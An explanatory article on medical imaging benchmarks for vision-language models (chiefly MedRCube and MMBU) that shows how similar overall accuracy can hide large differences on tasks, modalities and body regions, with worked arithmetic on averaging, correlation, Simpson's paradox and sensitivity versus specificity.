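# Overall accuracy and subtask results in medical imaging benchmarks

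## What a medical imaging benchmark score is made of

*MedRCube* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 AI models on the same 7,626 questions about medical images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 53.36% and 53.38%, but on questions about where in an image a lesion lies, GPT-5.1 scored 35.20% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.30%.

Vision-language models are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. A user can upload a chest X-ray, type a question about it, and get back a finding, a diagnosis or, if the question came with a list of options, a letter. Most earlier medical imaging programs did one job, such as telling a frontal chest X-ray from a lateral one, and a single score described such a program reasonably well. A vision-language model will attempt almost any question about almost any image. Some of these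 models are general-purpose products, and others are general-purpose models that a research group has trained further on medical images and text. According to Bao and colleagues, clinicians have begun to use them for decision support and to bring them into radiology workflows, so it matters how often the answers are right, and on which tasks.

Researchers usually test models with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that every model receives in the same form. When the questions are about medical images, they call the task medical visual question answering.

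### Items, tasks and cells

An item is one test question with its image and correct answer. The task is what the item asks for. Bao and colleagues arrange MedRCube's eight tasks in three levels meant to follow a radiologist's reasoning.

The lowest level, perception, covers recognising how an image was made. This includes the imaging technique, the view (the plane or angle of the picture) and the protocol, for instance whether an MRI scan is T1- or T2-weighted, two settings that make different tissues look bright. The middle level, semantics, covers naming an organ and locating a lesion or other anomaly. Bao and colleagues call the locating task region-of-interest grounding, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 score 19 points apart on it. The top level, cognition, covers abnormality diagnosis (naming a visible sign such as a nodule), disease diagnosis (naming the illness behind the signs) and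 severity grading (placing the illness on a scale).

| Level | Image | Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Heart MRI | "Which imaging technique was used to capture this scan?" | CT, MRI, ultrasound, PET-MR fusion | MRI |
| Semantics | Heart MRI with one structure marked | "Which body part is highlighted in this slice?" | Left ventricle, esophagus, right ventricle, myocardium of right ventricle | Right ventricle |
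| Cognition | Ultrasound with a red box | What problem does the boxed area show? | Sample wording only, without options | The disease or sign in the box |

The cognition example paraphrases sample wording from the instructions with which Bao and colleagues screened their items.

Each item also has labels for modality and body region. The modality is the imaging technique: X-ray, CT (cross-sections computed from many X-ray measurements), MRI (images made with magnetic fields and radio waves) or ultrasound. MedRCube has five body regions: brain, chest, heart, lungs and breast.

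A subtask result is a score on the items of one task, one modality, one body region or one finding. A cell is narrower and holds only the items that share one task, one modality and one body region. The two heart MRI items in the table belong to different cells because their tasks differ. Bao and colleagues call a cell a "competency voxel". Eight tasks, four modalities and five body regions make 160 possible cells, but some contain no items. MedRCube has only two ultrasound datasets, one of the brain and one of the breast, so all 24 cells for ultrasound of the heart, chest and lungs are empty.

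### Overall accuracy

Overall accuracy ignores all of these labels. It is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items:

overall accuracy = (correct answers ÷ all items) × 100%

Every item counts equally toward the total, so larger groups of items affect it more. Bao and colleagues list item counts for each source dataset in MedRCube, and these give the number of items in each body region. Multiplying that number by GPT-5.1's published score for the region gives the number of items the model got right.

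| Body region | Items | Share of all items | Correct answers, GPT-5.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1,229 | 16.1% | 508 | 41.33% |
| Chest | 3,201 | 42.0% | 1,985 | 62.01% |
| Heart | 420 | 5.5% | 224 | 53.33% |
| Lungs | 1,055 | 13.8% | 656 | 62.18% |
| Breast | 721 | 9.5% | 277 | 38.42% |
| ROCOv2 items, in no cell | 1,000 | 13.1% | 419 | 41.9% |
| All | 7,626 | 100% | 4,069 | 53.36% |

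The same arithmetic gives Claude Opus 4.5 a total of 4,071 correct answers. The two models are two items apart out of 7,626.

Bao and colleagues list the chest and lung datasets together as one group of 4,256 items. The five collections of lung scans contain 1,055 items, a total that reproduces the published lung percentages, which leaves 3,201 for the chest. The lung collections are almost all CT and the chest items are nearly all X-rays, so setting 62.18% for lungs against 62.01% for chest is mostly a comparison of CT with X-ray, not of two anatomical regions.

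The other row is ROCOv2, a large collection of captioned radiology images. Bao and colleagues found its images incompatible with their cells and left them out of the breakdowns by modality and body region, but the items still count towards the total. They also appear to supply all the items for two tasks, view recognition and protocol recognition. The published percentages fit 300 items for the first task and 700 for the second, or 1,000 in all. GPT-5.1 scored 61.00% on the first and 33.71% on the second, which is 183 and 236 correct answers. Together these make 419, exactly what remains after subtracting its correct answers in the five body regions from its total of 4,069.

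Including or excluding ROCOv2 visibly changes a model's overall accuracy. For Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, Bao and colleagues report 59.86% in their results table (4,565 correct answers out of 7,626) and 63.25% in their discussion of model size (4,191 out of 6,626, without ROCOv2). Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's score from the table with another's from the discussion introduces a gap of about three points that has nothing to do with the models. Overall accuracy should therefore be reported with its denominator.

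### How Bao and colleagues built and ran MedRCube

MedRCube's items, published in April 2026, come from 36 existing datasets, many of them made for other purposes, such as training software to outline organs. Bao and colleagues set the original task labels aside and derived new items from whatever information came with each image. A scanner tag supports a question about modality, an organ outline supports a question about anatomy, and a recorded diagnosis supports a question about disease, so one image can supply several items. For three-dimensional scans, the benchmark keeps only the slice with the largest annotated area or, failing that, the middle slice. A radiologist would scroll through the whole stack, and even a high MedRCube score is not evidence that a model could do the same.

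Each question's wording comes from a pool of templates that medical experts vetted. To find wrong options for questions about disease, Bao and colleagues searched a database of disease characteristics for similar illnesses and had a language model propose further candidates. For questions with a small, fixed set of answers, such as those about imaging modality, they drew the options from a list that people had checked.

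According to the repository for Bao, Chen and colleagues' *MedRCube* (2026), clinicians reviewed the finished items, but the paper describes a more limited final check. GPT-5.1 checked the items against a rubric, and one doctoral candidate in clinical medicine judged a random 50 by the same rubric. The two agreed on every criterion for 84% of those 50 items, and on each single criterion at least 90% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but 50 is a small sample of 7,626 items, and GPT-5.1 is also one of the models under test.

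Each model received the question, the options and an instruction to answer with the letter of the option it chose. Bao and colleagues set the models to pick their most likely answer every time, to keep random variation small, and switched off the optional modes in which a model reasons through a problem before answering. A model that gains a lot from reasoning could therefore do better than its score suggests.

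Of the 33 models, four are commercial, 14 are medical and 15 are general-purpose models with downloadable weights. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, came first with 62.55%, and many of the others scored between about 45% and 55%. The newest models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is best today. They remain useful for showing how overall accuracy relates to subtask results, because Bao and colleagues published 17 subtask results for every model.

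The repository omits the images for more than 1,000 items because the original licences forbid redistribution, so anyone rerunning the test on a current model first has to get them from the original providers. The accompanying code writes out the overall score, the score for each label, and the score for each cell.

### MMBU

D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested several of those successors in *MMBU*, a benchmark that appeared in June 2026. In the autumn they added newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. MMBU is broader than MedRCube, with about 78,000 items from 410 datasets. It covers 11 modalities, divided into 35 submodalities, which are more specific techniques such as phase contrast microscopy within microscopy. Much of the material is laboratory imaging that radiologists would not handle.

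In ungrounded classification, a model labels the whole image. In grounded classification, it labels a region marked by a box or an outline. In object detection, it is given a target's name and must provide the box around it. Each task has a closed format, in which the model picks from a list, and an open format, in which it produces the answer itself. D'Cunha and colleagues count grounded classification with boxes and with outlines separately, which makes eight combinations of task and format.

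Scoring depends on the question format. For closed questions, a program extracts the chosen option and compares it with the correct one. For open classification questions, another language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. An open detection answer is correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the eight models that D'Cunha and colleagues ran on all eight combinations, on about 25,000 items:

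| Task | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the whole image | 0.580 | 0.322 |
| Classification of a region in a box | 0.468 | 0.326 |
| Classification of an outlined region | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Object detection | 0.612 | 0.243 |

The headline figure for this model, 0.453, is an equal-weight average (also called a macro average), not an overall accuracy. D'Cunha and colleagues add the eight scores and divide by eight, regardless of how many items are behind each. Comparing 0.453 with Lingshu-32B's 62.55% on MedRCube would be meaningless, because four of the eight scores come from open questions, whereas every MedRCube item has answer options.

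Even within MMBU, scores for one model can come from different set-ups. On closed object detection, Claude Opus 5 has an accuracy of 0.488 in the eight-part evaluation and an F1 of 0.203 in a larger comparison of 21 models. F1 balances the share of a model's answers that are right against the share of right answers that it finds. The eight-part evaluation also used a smaller set of items, with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and include background details about the image. D'Cunha and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to capability alone, and capability cannot explain this one because the model is the same.

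They also set aside 12,465 open questions as a hard set and published the answers to 3,162 of them. Keeping the other 9,303 answers private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, whether or not they mean to.

### Earlier benchmarks

Early benchmarks in this field used small datasets and reported few numbers. VQA-RAD, from 2018, has about 3,000 items on radiology images from teaching cases. SLAKE, from 2021, has about 2,000 by D'Cunha and colleagues' count, with questions in English and Chinese. According to *Med CMR* (2026), a later benchmark, both tested recognition and factual understanding rather than reasoning. In 2024, OmniMedVQA turned 73 classification datasets into 128,000 items, and GMAI-MMBench drew 26,000 items from 284 datasets across 18 clinical tasks.

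Bao and colleagues write that medical imaging benchmarks usually report a single aggregate score or a coarse breakdown by modality or body region. OmniMedVQA broke results down mainly by modality. GMAI-MMBench sorted its items into a more detailed tree of categories. D'Cunha and colleagues point out, however, that benchmarks of this generation often lack information such as the institution that produced an image, which is needed to check whether a model works on images from a different hospital's scanners.

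Missing labels do not always explain why papers leave out subtask results. In *Slake lite*, a copy of SLAKE on the Hugging Face platform, the question "Does this image look normal?" about a chest X-ray is labelled with its location (lung), modality, answer format (closed) and type of content (abnormality). The labels distinguish nine locations and ten types of content, so a breakdown was always possible. The difficulty is that 2,000 items spread over 90 combinations of location and content leave only about 22 for each.

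## Why models with similar totals differ on subtasks

Bao and colleagues noticed that a large share of their 33 models have an overall accuracy between roughly 45% and 55%, and concluded that models with quite different abilities end up with similar totals. Their results table supports this. Fourteen models fall inside the band: three commercial models, six general-purpose models with downloadable weights and five medical models. Three more score less than a percentage point above it. The 14 models' scores differ widely on most of the subtasks that make up the total.

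| Score | Lowest of the 14 | Highest of the 14 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.34% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 54.43% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 8.1 |
| View recognition | 1.67% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 64.33% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.7 |
| MRI | 28.42% (HealthGPT-XL32) | 62.63% (HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B) | 34.2 |
| Breast | 24.69% (Hulu-Med-14B) | 55.06% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 30.4 |
| Ultrasound | 25.38% (Hulu-Med-14B) | 44.93% (HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B) | 19.6 |
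| X-ray | 51.40% (Hulu-Med-4B) | 61.34% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 9.9 |

X-ray has the narrowest spread of all 17 subtask results, and it is still wider than the spread of the totals.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, has the lowest total of the 14 and ranks 22nd of all 33 models by overall accuracy, but it has the highest breast score of the 33. On view recognition, it answered only five of 300 questions correctly (1.67%), while random guessing would get about 71. A model that did not know the views would score near the guessing level, so this one probably either confused them consistently or gave answers that the scoring program could not read. Without it, the lowest view recognition score in the band is 26.33%, and the gap is still 38 points.

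### A tie made of large differences

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by only two correct answers in total. Bao and colleagues do not list the number of items per task, so the counts below are inferred from the published percentages. Only certain counts give whole numbers of correct answers at those percentages. The counts below do so for both models and add up to 7,626, and the correct answers add up to each model's total.

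| Task | Items | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude's lead in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality recognition | 1,032 | 85.66% | 85.37% | −3 |
| View recognition | 300 | 61.00% | 64.33% | +10 |
| Protocol recognition | 700 | 33.71% | 33.29% | −3 |
| Organ recognition | 1,067 | 74.70% | 73.76% | −10 |
| Locating a lesion | 1,000 | 35.20% | 54.30% | +191 |
| Abnormality diagnosis | 514 | 21.79% | 20.23% | −8 |
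| Disease diagnosis | 2,445 | 52.84% | 44.05% | −215 |
| Severity grading | 568 | 37.50% | 44.54% | +40 |
| All | 7,626 | 53.36% | 53.38% | +2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gets 241 more answers right on three tasks and 239 fewer on the other five. Nearly all of these differences come from locating lesions, where it is far ahead, and diagnosing diseases, where it is well behind.

A gap on one task changes overall accuracy by the gap times the task's share of the items. Locating lesions makes up 13.1% of the items, so a 19.1-point lead there adds 2.5 points to the total. Disease diagnosis makes up 32.1%, so an 8.8-point deficit subtracts 2.8. Weighting the tasks differently would separate the tied totals (an equal-weight average of the eight tasks gives Claude Opus 4.5 52.5 and GPT-5.1 50.3), but the gaps on individual tasks would stay the same. The lesion and diagnosis gaps are both much larger than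 the sampling noise for groups of 1,000 and 2,445 items.

A breakdown by body region would have hidden most of the difference between the models. The largest gap for any region is 7.4 points, on lungs, because each region includes both locating and diagnosis questions, and the models' gaps on the two partly cancel, as they do in the overall score.

The medical models HealthGPT-XL32 and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B have totals of 47.13% and 47.11%, but HealthGPT-XL32 is 22 points ahead on abnormality diagnosis, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B is 20 points ahead on MRI and 24 on heart images. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) tested 10 models on 1,000 items and found a similar pattern. Scores differed substantially by modality and question type, but the gaps among the best models were not statistically significant.

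*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. It tested 32 models on judging which of two answers about a medical image was better. InternVL3-8B and GLM-4v agreed with human experts almost equally often overall, at 62.30% and 62.19%. On abdominal images they scored 48.10% and 62.03%, but the difference is only 11 answers out of 79.

### Cancellation between two versions of one model

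Totals can also change little when a developer changes a model substantially. In *MedBenchAgent*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to build a breast-imaging benchmark and tested 12 models on it. Their multiple-choice total is the equally weighted average of scores on six task groups. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, differ by only 0.60 points on this total.

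The reasoning version gained 27.09 points on describing the attributes of a lesion. It lost points on the other five task groups: 9.37 on breast anatomy, 7.50 on whether a lesion is benign or malignant, 4.85 on diagnosis, 1.22 on the type of finding and 0.53 on the standard assessment category. Averaged over the six groups, the gain adds 4.52 points to the total and the losses subtract 3.91.

The 27-point gain is an average over seven attributes. Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 76.6% on skin thickening and from 11.4% to 63.4% on the halo around a lesion, but fell from 37.3% to 22.2% on posterior features (how the tissue behind a lesion looks on ultrasound). Skin thickening and halo alone account for 18 of the 27 points. Reasoning changes this model's accuracy on nearly every type of question about breast images, even though the total makes it look as if reasoning has no effect.

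D'Cunha and colleagues found the same pattern in individual questions when they compared medical models with their general-purpose base models. On closed classification questions, Lingshu-32B did better than its base model on 13.8% and worse on 12.4%. Its net gain was 1.4 points, although the two models' results differed on about a quarter of the questions.

### What averaging does to the spread

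The same arithmetic applies beyond these cases. Suppose that a benchmark has K subtasks and that the models' scores on each have the same standard deviation, SD, which measures how far a typical model is from the average. Let r be the average correlation between subtasks. It is 1 if the models have the same order and the same gaps between their scores on every subtask, and 0 if a model's score on one subtask is unrelated to its score on another.

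The variance (the standard deviation squared) of a sum of K scores has K terms of size SD², one for each subtask, and K(K − 1) terms of size r × SD², one for each ordered pair of subtasks. Dividing the sum by K to get the mean divides the variance by K², which leaves

variance of the mean = SD² × (1/K + (1 − 1/K) × r)

If a benchmark has eight subtasks, models' scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between any two subtasks is r = 0.25, the variance of the equal-weight average is 100 × (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.25) = 34.4, so its standard deviation is 5.9 points. With r = 0 it is 3.5 points. Average scores are as spread out as subtask scores only when r = 1. Adding more subtasks narrows the spread of the averages, but with r = 0.25 it stays above 5 points because averaging cancels only the variation specific to each subtask.

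Variance that averages out of the total remains in the subtasks. A model's score on one subtask differs from its own average with a variance of SD² × (1 − 1/K) × (1 − r). In the example this is 65.6, a standard deviation of 8.1 points. For two models with identical averages, the gap on any one subtask therefore has a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap will be 20 points or more on about one subtask in twelve. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on one of eight tasks is roughly in line with this estimate.

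The example's numbers are realistic for MedRCube. Across all 33 models, the standard deviations of the eight task scores average 11.0 points, and the equal-weight average of the eight scores has a standard deviation of 8.0. The formula then gives an r of about 0.45. Two models, LLaVA-Med-7B and MedDr-40B, have totals within three points of random guessing and do badly almost everywhere, which raises the correlation. Without them, r is just under 0.4.

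### Subtasks that separate nobody

The formula assumes that models' scores vary equally on every subtask, but on some they barely vary. A subtask that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, adds about the same amount to every total and dilutes the differences from other subtasks.

In MedRCube, 22 of the 33 models scored between 79% and 92% on modality recognition. Every model scored between 26% and 45% on severity grading, where random guessing would score 28.52%. These two tasks make up 21% of the items, so if two models scored the same on both, a 10-point lead on the remaining items would shrink to 7.9 points overall. View recognition separates the models more than any other task, with a standard deviation of 17 points, but it has only 300 items and so has little effect on the total.

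In the larger of D'Cunha and colleagues' two comparisons, 20 of 21 models scored below random choice (0.172) on object detection when given answer options. The exception was Claude Opus 5, at 0.203. Without options, most scores were close to zero. A total that included these results would rank models almost entirely on the other tasks while appearing to cover detection.

### How MedRCube's cells correlate

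The result depends on r, which Bao and colleagues measured between individual cells by calculating Spearman's correlation across the 33 models for each pair of cells. This correlation compares how the models rank in the two cells. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar cells into groups, and found three groups.

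Cluster A consists mostly of modality recognition and organ recognition. The average correlation within it is 0.405, so a model that does well on one of these cells tends to do well on the others, though with many exceptions. Cluster B contains the diagnosis and grading cells. The average correlation between clusters is 0.253. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a persistent gap between perceiving what an image shows and reasoning about it. Their task hierarchy places organ recognition one level above perception, but its scores cluster with those of perception tasks.

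Cluster C holds breast cells and certain lung and brain cells. The most coherent parts of clusters A and B are X-ray and CT cells, which have many public datasets. Bao and colleagues therefore connect the grouping to training data, suggesting that models develop consistent behaviour where developers have a lot to train on. If so, differences in training would explain why two models of similar general quality are good at different things. Breast imaging fits this explanation poorly, because nearly all models do badly on it even though it makes up about 15% of public datasets.

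Benchmark cells for the brain look the most isolated. Their average correlation is 0.219 with cells from other regions and only 0.089 with one another. Bao and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have tuned models to score well on brain images without improving them more broadly, or the brain cells might require very different skills. When they compared brain cells within a single modality, the isolation largely disappeared and sometimes reversed, which favours the second explanation. The mix of images also supports it, since the 1,229 brain items comprise 759 ultrasound, 235 CT and 235 MRI items, which have little in common visually.

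These correlations probably understate how much the cells have in common. Some cells are small, and sampling noise in them distorts the ranking of models, which lowers their correlations with other cells. This is one reason whole tasks in MedRCube correlate at about 0.4, while single cells from different clusters correlate at 0.25. Many of the 33 models also belong to the same few families, so they are not independent cases.

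### Evidence for a common ability

Bao and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this. They gave each model one score for brain items and another for everything else, and the two scores correlated at 0.845, so a model that does well on brain images usually does well on the rest.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose that two groups have 10 cells each and that every pair of cells, within or between groups, correlates at 0.25. The correlation between the two group averages is then

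r ÷ (1/K + (1 − 1/K) × r) = 0.25 ÷ 0.325 = 0.77

Averaging over enough cells cancels what is specific to each one and keeps what they share, so even a weak common factor becomes prominent. The 0.845 is good evidence that a common ability exists, but much weaker evidence of how well that ability predicts any particular cell.

Studies of general-purpose benchmarks find a much stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. The share is almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where up to two further factors are detectable, and 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers economic benchmarks for the strongest models. When all correlations equal r, the share of variance on the first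 principal component (the single weighted sum that captures the most variation) is the bracket in the variance formula, so a share of 75% across 10 benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72, far above anything in MedRCube.

Part of the contrast comes from which models a study includes. If they range from tiny models to the most capable ones, scores on almost any set of tasks will be highly correlated, because the large models beat the tiny ones on every task. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between scores on different document tasks across 45 models. The average falls to 0.09 after controlling for each model's general ability, measured by its mean score on the remaining tasks. With this control, pairs of tasks from the same family of skills have a correlation of 0.38, and pairs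 from different families have a correlation of 0.07.

Selecting models with similar totals works much like that statistical control. It holds the common ability roughly constant, so the remaining differences are mostly specific to each task. Models in the 45–55 band can therefore differ widely on subtasks even if models in general share a strong common factor.

In D'Cunha and colleagues' comparison of 21 models, Claude Opus 5 has the top score in all eight combinations of task and format, as expected of a model well ahead of the others in general ability. In MedRCube, no model is so far ahead, and seven different models lead the eight tasks. Lingshu-32B, which ranks first overall, leads only organ recognition and disease diagnosis.

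Fu and colleagues compared 12 models, which form 66 pairs, and counted how many pairs change order between the total and each task. On each multiple-choice task, 12 to 24 pairs are reversed. These counts slightly understate the disagreement because each task is part of the total. For drawing a box around a lesion, which the total leaves out, 28 to 34 pairs are reversed. Unrelated rankings would reverse about 33, so the multiple-choice total gives almost no information about which model locates lesions better.

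### What a lead on the total predicts

The same statistical model can predict a lead on a single subtask from a lead on the total. A model that leads by five points on an equal-weight average has an expected lead of five points on each subtask, but the actual leads vary widely, by an amount that depends on r. The table assumes eight subtasks, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 10 points on each. Its last three columns give the chance that the model with the higher total is also better on a given subtask.

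| Average correlation r | Standard deviation of the total | Lead of 2 points | Lead of 5 points | Lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.25 (MedRCube cells from different clusters) | 5.9 | 57% | 67% | 81% |
| 0.45 (MedRCube's eight tasks) | 7.2 | 58% | 69% | 85% |
| 0.75 (general-purpose benchmarks) | 8.8 | 62% | 78% | 93% |

In every row, a two-point lead in overall accuracy predicts which model leads on a given subtask little better than chance, even if the totals contain no sampling noise. A ten-point lead is a reasonable guide. Lingshu-32B scores 9.2 points higher than GPT-5.1 overall and leads on six of the eight tasks, trailing on view recognition and severity grading.

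When subtasks depend on a common ability, the total is useful for sorting models that are far apart. The more they depend on it, the smaller the differences for which the total is useful. A buyer can use MedRCube's totals to rule out the models that barely beat guessing. Inside the band, where no two models are more than 8.1 points apart, even the largest lead gives a model only about an 80% chance of scoring higher on a given task, and most leads are smaller.

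Even a model with a large overall lead can trail on a subtask. Lingshu-32B is 16 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B overall but 12 points behind it on breast images. Under the table's assumptions, with r at 0.45, such a reversal has about a 5% chance of occurring on any one subtask. Some reversals of this size are bound to occur across 33 models and 17 subtask results, and identifying them requires the subtask results.

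## Choosing the breakdown and the metric for each subtask

Benchmark items can be grouped by any of their labels or by combinations of labels. Each grouping reveals some failures and hides others, so a benchmark can report subtask results and still omit the important ones. The choice of metric matters as much. If 5% of cases show a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" when asked about the condition has 95% accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy and 0% sensitivity.

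### Which labels to split by

Results are worth splitting by a label if someone would act differently on the separate scores. A stroke unit that wants a model to spot bleeding on head CTs needs the score for that task, modality and region, and a score for all brain images or all CTs is a poor substitute. Task is usually the best label to split by first. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied on MedRCube overall, but their scores differed by task, and most of that difference was hidden when the results were split by body region.

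*SPARC-Rad* (2026), a benchmark of 300 questions on spatial and anatomical reasoning, recommends reporting accuracy by modality, anatomical category, body region and reasoning type. Reasoning type is the least common of these breakdowns. It scores telling left from right separately from identifying the body part in view, even when questions about the same X-ray test both.

Benchmark builders tend to split by whatever labels their datasets have, and some of those labels make bad subtasks. Fu and colleagues compared the tasks their AI agents proposed for three breast-imaging datasets with a list of 21 tasks researchers had fixed beforehand. The agents found 20 of the 21 and proposed three that the researchers rejected. One was naming the view of a mammogram, which a model could read off a marker printed on the image. Another asked for the type of finding in an ultrasound dataset, but the answer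 came from the same tissue-analysis field as the diagnosis, so its score would have duplicated the diagnosis score. The third, locating a named lesion, was the same as ordinary lesion detection in that dataset. Language models that proposed all the tasks in a single step made cruder mistakes, such as asking for the modality in a dataset where it never varies, or for the patient's symptoms, which no image shows.

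How finely to split a benchmark depends on how many images are available as well as on the question. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, wanted equal numbers of chest X-rays for every combination of sex, age band, finding and label, but they had only five images of men over 80 with pneumonia. They dropped pneumonia from the audit and merged the two oldest age bands, so they could not detect a failure specific to patients over 80. This was a reasonable choice, because small groups give noisy scores and a grid with gaps makes comparisons between its rows unfair.

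### Why one-way tables mislead

Bao and colleagues report MedRCube's results separately by task, modality and body region. Each breakdown ignores the other labels, so each row has its own mixture of them.

Gemini-3-Pro scored 88.81% on heart items, the highest score that any of the 33 models reached on a body region, but this may not measure how well it diagnoses heart disease. The 420 heart items come from four cardiac MRI datasets of 105 items each, which research groups made mainly to train software to outline parts of the heart. Such data suit questions about the highlighted chamber or the imaging technique. Some items may still test diagnosis, since one of the four datasets covers several heart diseases. But three chest and lung datasets, made for outlining organs or aligning scans, also supply exactly 105 items each, which suggests that Bao and colleagues created the items in the same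 way for all seven.

View recognition probably contributes nothing to the heart score, because its items all appear to come from ROCOv2. The score seems to measure mostly whether a model can name a structure and recognise an MRI scan. The paper does not give the task mix for each region, but anyone quoting a heart score can work it out by counting the task labels in the items that Bao and colleagues released.

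The MRI scores show how much a one-way table can hide. Of the 760 MRI items, 420 are heart scans and the other 340 are brain and lung scans. Subtracting a model's correct heart answers from its correct MRI answers gives the number it got right among those 340.

| MRI items | Number | Gemini-3-Pro | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 420 | 88.8% (373 correct) | 69.8% (293 correct) |
| Brain and lungs | 340 | 33.8% (115 correct) | 70.3% (239 correct) |
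| All MRI | 760 | 64.2% (488 correct) | 70.0% (532 correct) |

Lingshu-32B's published MRI score is about six points higher than Gemini-3-Pro's, but it scores 19 points lower on heart scans and 36 points higher on the rest. This split does not identify the cause, because heart scans and brain scans probably come with different questions. Gemini-3-Pro may be weak on brain MRI or on the tasks that the brain items happen to contain.

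A mixture of tasks can even reverse a comparison. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a relationship between two variables changes direction when one divides the population into parts, as *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines it. Suppose that a model gets these results on two regions (the numbers are invented):

| Task | Heart | Brain |
|---|---|---|
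| Naming an organ | 304 of 380 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Diagnosing a disease | 12 of 40 (30%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| Both tasks | 316 of 420 (75%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |

The model does better on brain images than on heart images at both tasks, but its overall heart score is almost 28 points higher because most of the heart questions are easy.

This full reversal cannot happen between two models that answer the same items, because both have the same mix of items in every row, so a model that leads in every cell also leads in every total. It can happen when comparing one row with another, or when comparing models that answered different items, for instance because one model refused some questions and the scorer left them out.

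MedRCube's brain items show a second kind of mixture. The benchmark's brain cells correlated poorly with one another until Bao and colleagues compared them within one modality. All 759 brain ultrasound items, 62% of the region, come from one dataset, made for aligning ultrasound with MRI to correct for shifts in brain tissue. The CT items come from a dataset on bleeding in the skull and the MRI items from one on brain tumours. Splitting brain images by modality therefore also splits them by disease and source, and MedRCube cannot show which of the three made the cells differ so much. A brain score that is mostly ultrasound is of little use to the stroke unit. A grid of item counts by task, modality and region would reveal these mixtures before anyone runs a model.

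### Hidden stratification

Some groups of images have no label at all. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described how a medical imaging model with good average performance can fail on clinically important subsets, a problem they called hidden stratification. Much of the later work on subtask results starts from this concern. According to Kale and Bajwa, the original work dealt with visual subtypes within a finding, while their own audit tests for failure on a whole finding.

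Pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse, has a hidden subtype of this kind. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube through the chest wall to drain the air, and some X-rays labelled as pneumothorax were taken with the tube already in place. A model could score well by recognising the tube and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Splitting the results by age, sex or X-ray view would not reveal this.

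According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in practice often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups and arise from cues such as artefacts specific to one hospital, and these groups do not always match the labels that developers have. Similar scores across the available labels are therefore weak evidence that no group has poor results. Finding the missed groups is laborious because someone with clinical training has to look through the wrong answers, and some of the right ones, for a feature they share.

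### Recall, specificity and balanced accuracy

For a yes/no question about a finding, accuracy combines two kinds of success, finding the condition when it is there and ruling it out when it is not. The audit by Kale and Bajwa supplies a good example. They showed MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, 432 X-rays with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 432 without. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

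| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis present | 409 | 23 | 432 |
| Atelectasis absent | 295 | 137 | 432 |

Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of images with the finding that the model gets right, here 409 ÷ 432 = 94.7%. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it gets right, or 137 ÷ 432 = 31.7%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 63.2%. MedGemma-4B finds nearly all the atelectasis because it answers "yes" to most images, and it wrongly flags 68% of the images without it.

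Balanced accuracy matters most when a finding is rare. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that 4.7% of the images in ChestX-ray14, the collection used for the audit, show pneumothorax. A model that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 95.3% on the whole collection. Its recall would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin flip.

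A balanced test set does not show a model's precision in practice, which is the share of its "yes" answers that would be right. On pneumothorax, MedGemma-4B has a recall of 37.7% and a specificity of about 95%. Among 1,000 X-rays with ChestX-ray14's rate of pneumothorax, it would find 18 of the 47 cases and raise about 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its "yes" answers would be right. Readers can use recall and specificity to repeat this calculation for any rate of disease, which is a good reason to publish both instead of only their mean.

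### Kale and Bajwa's audit of seven findings

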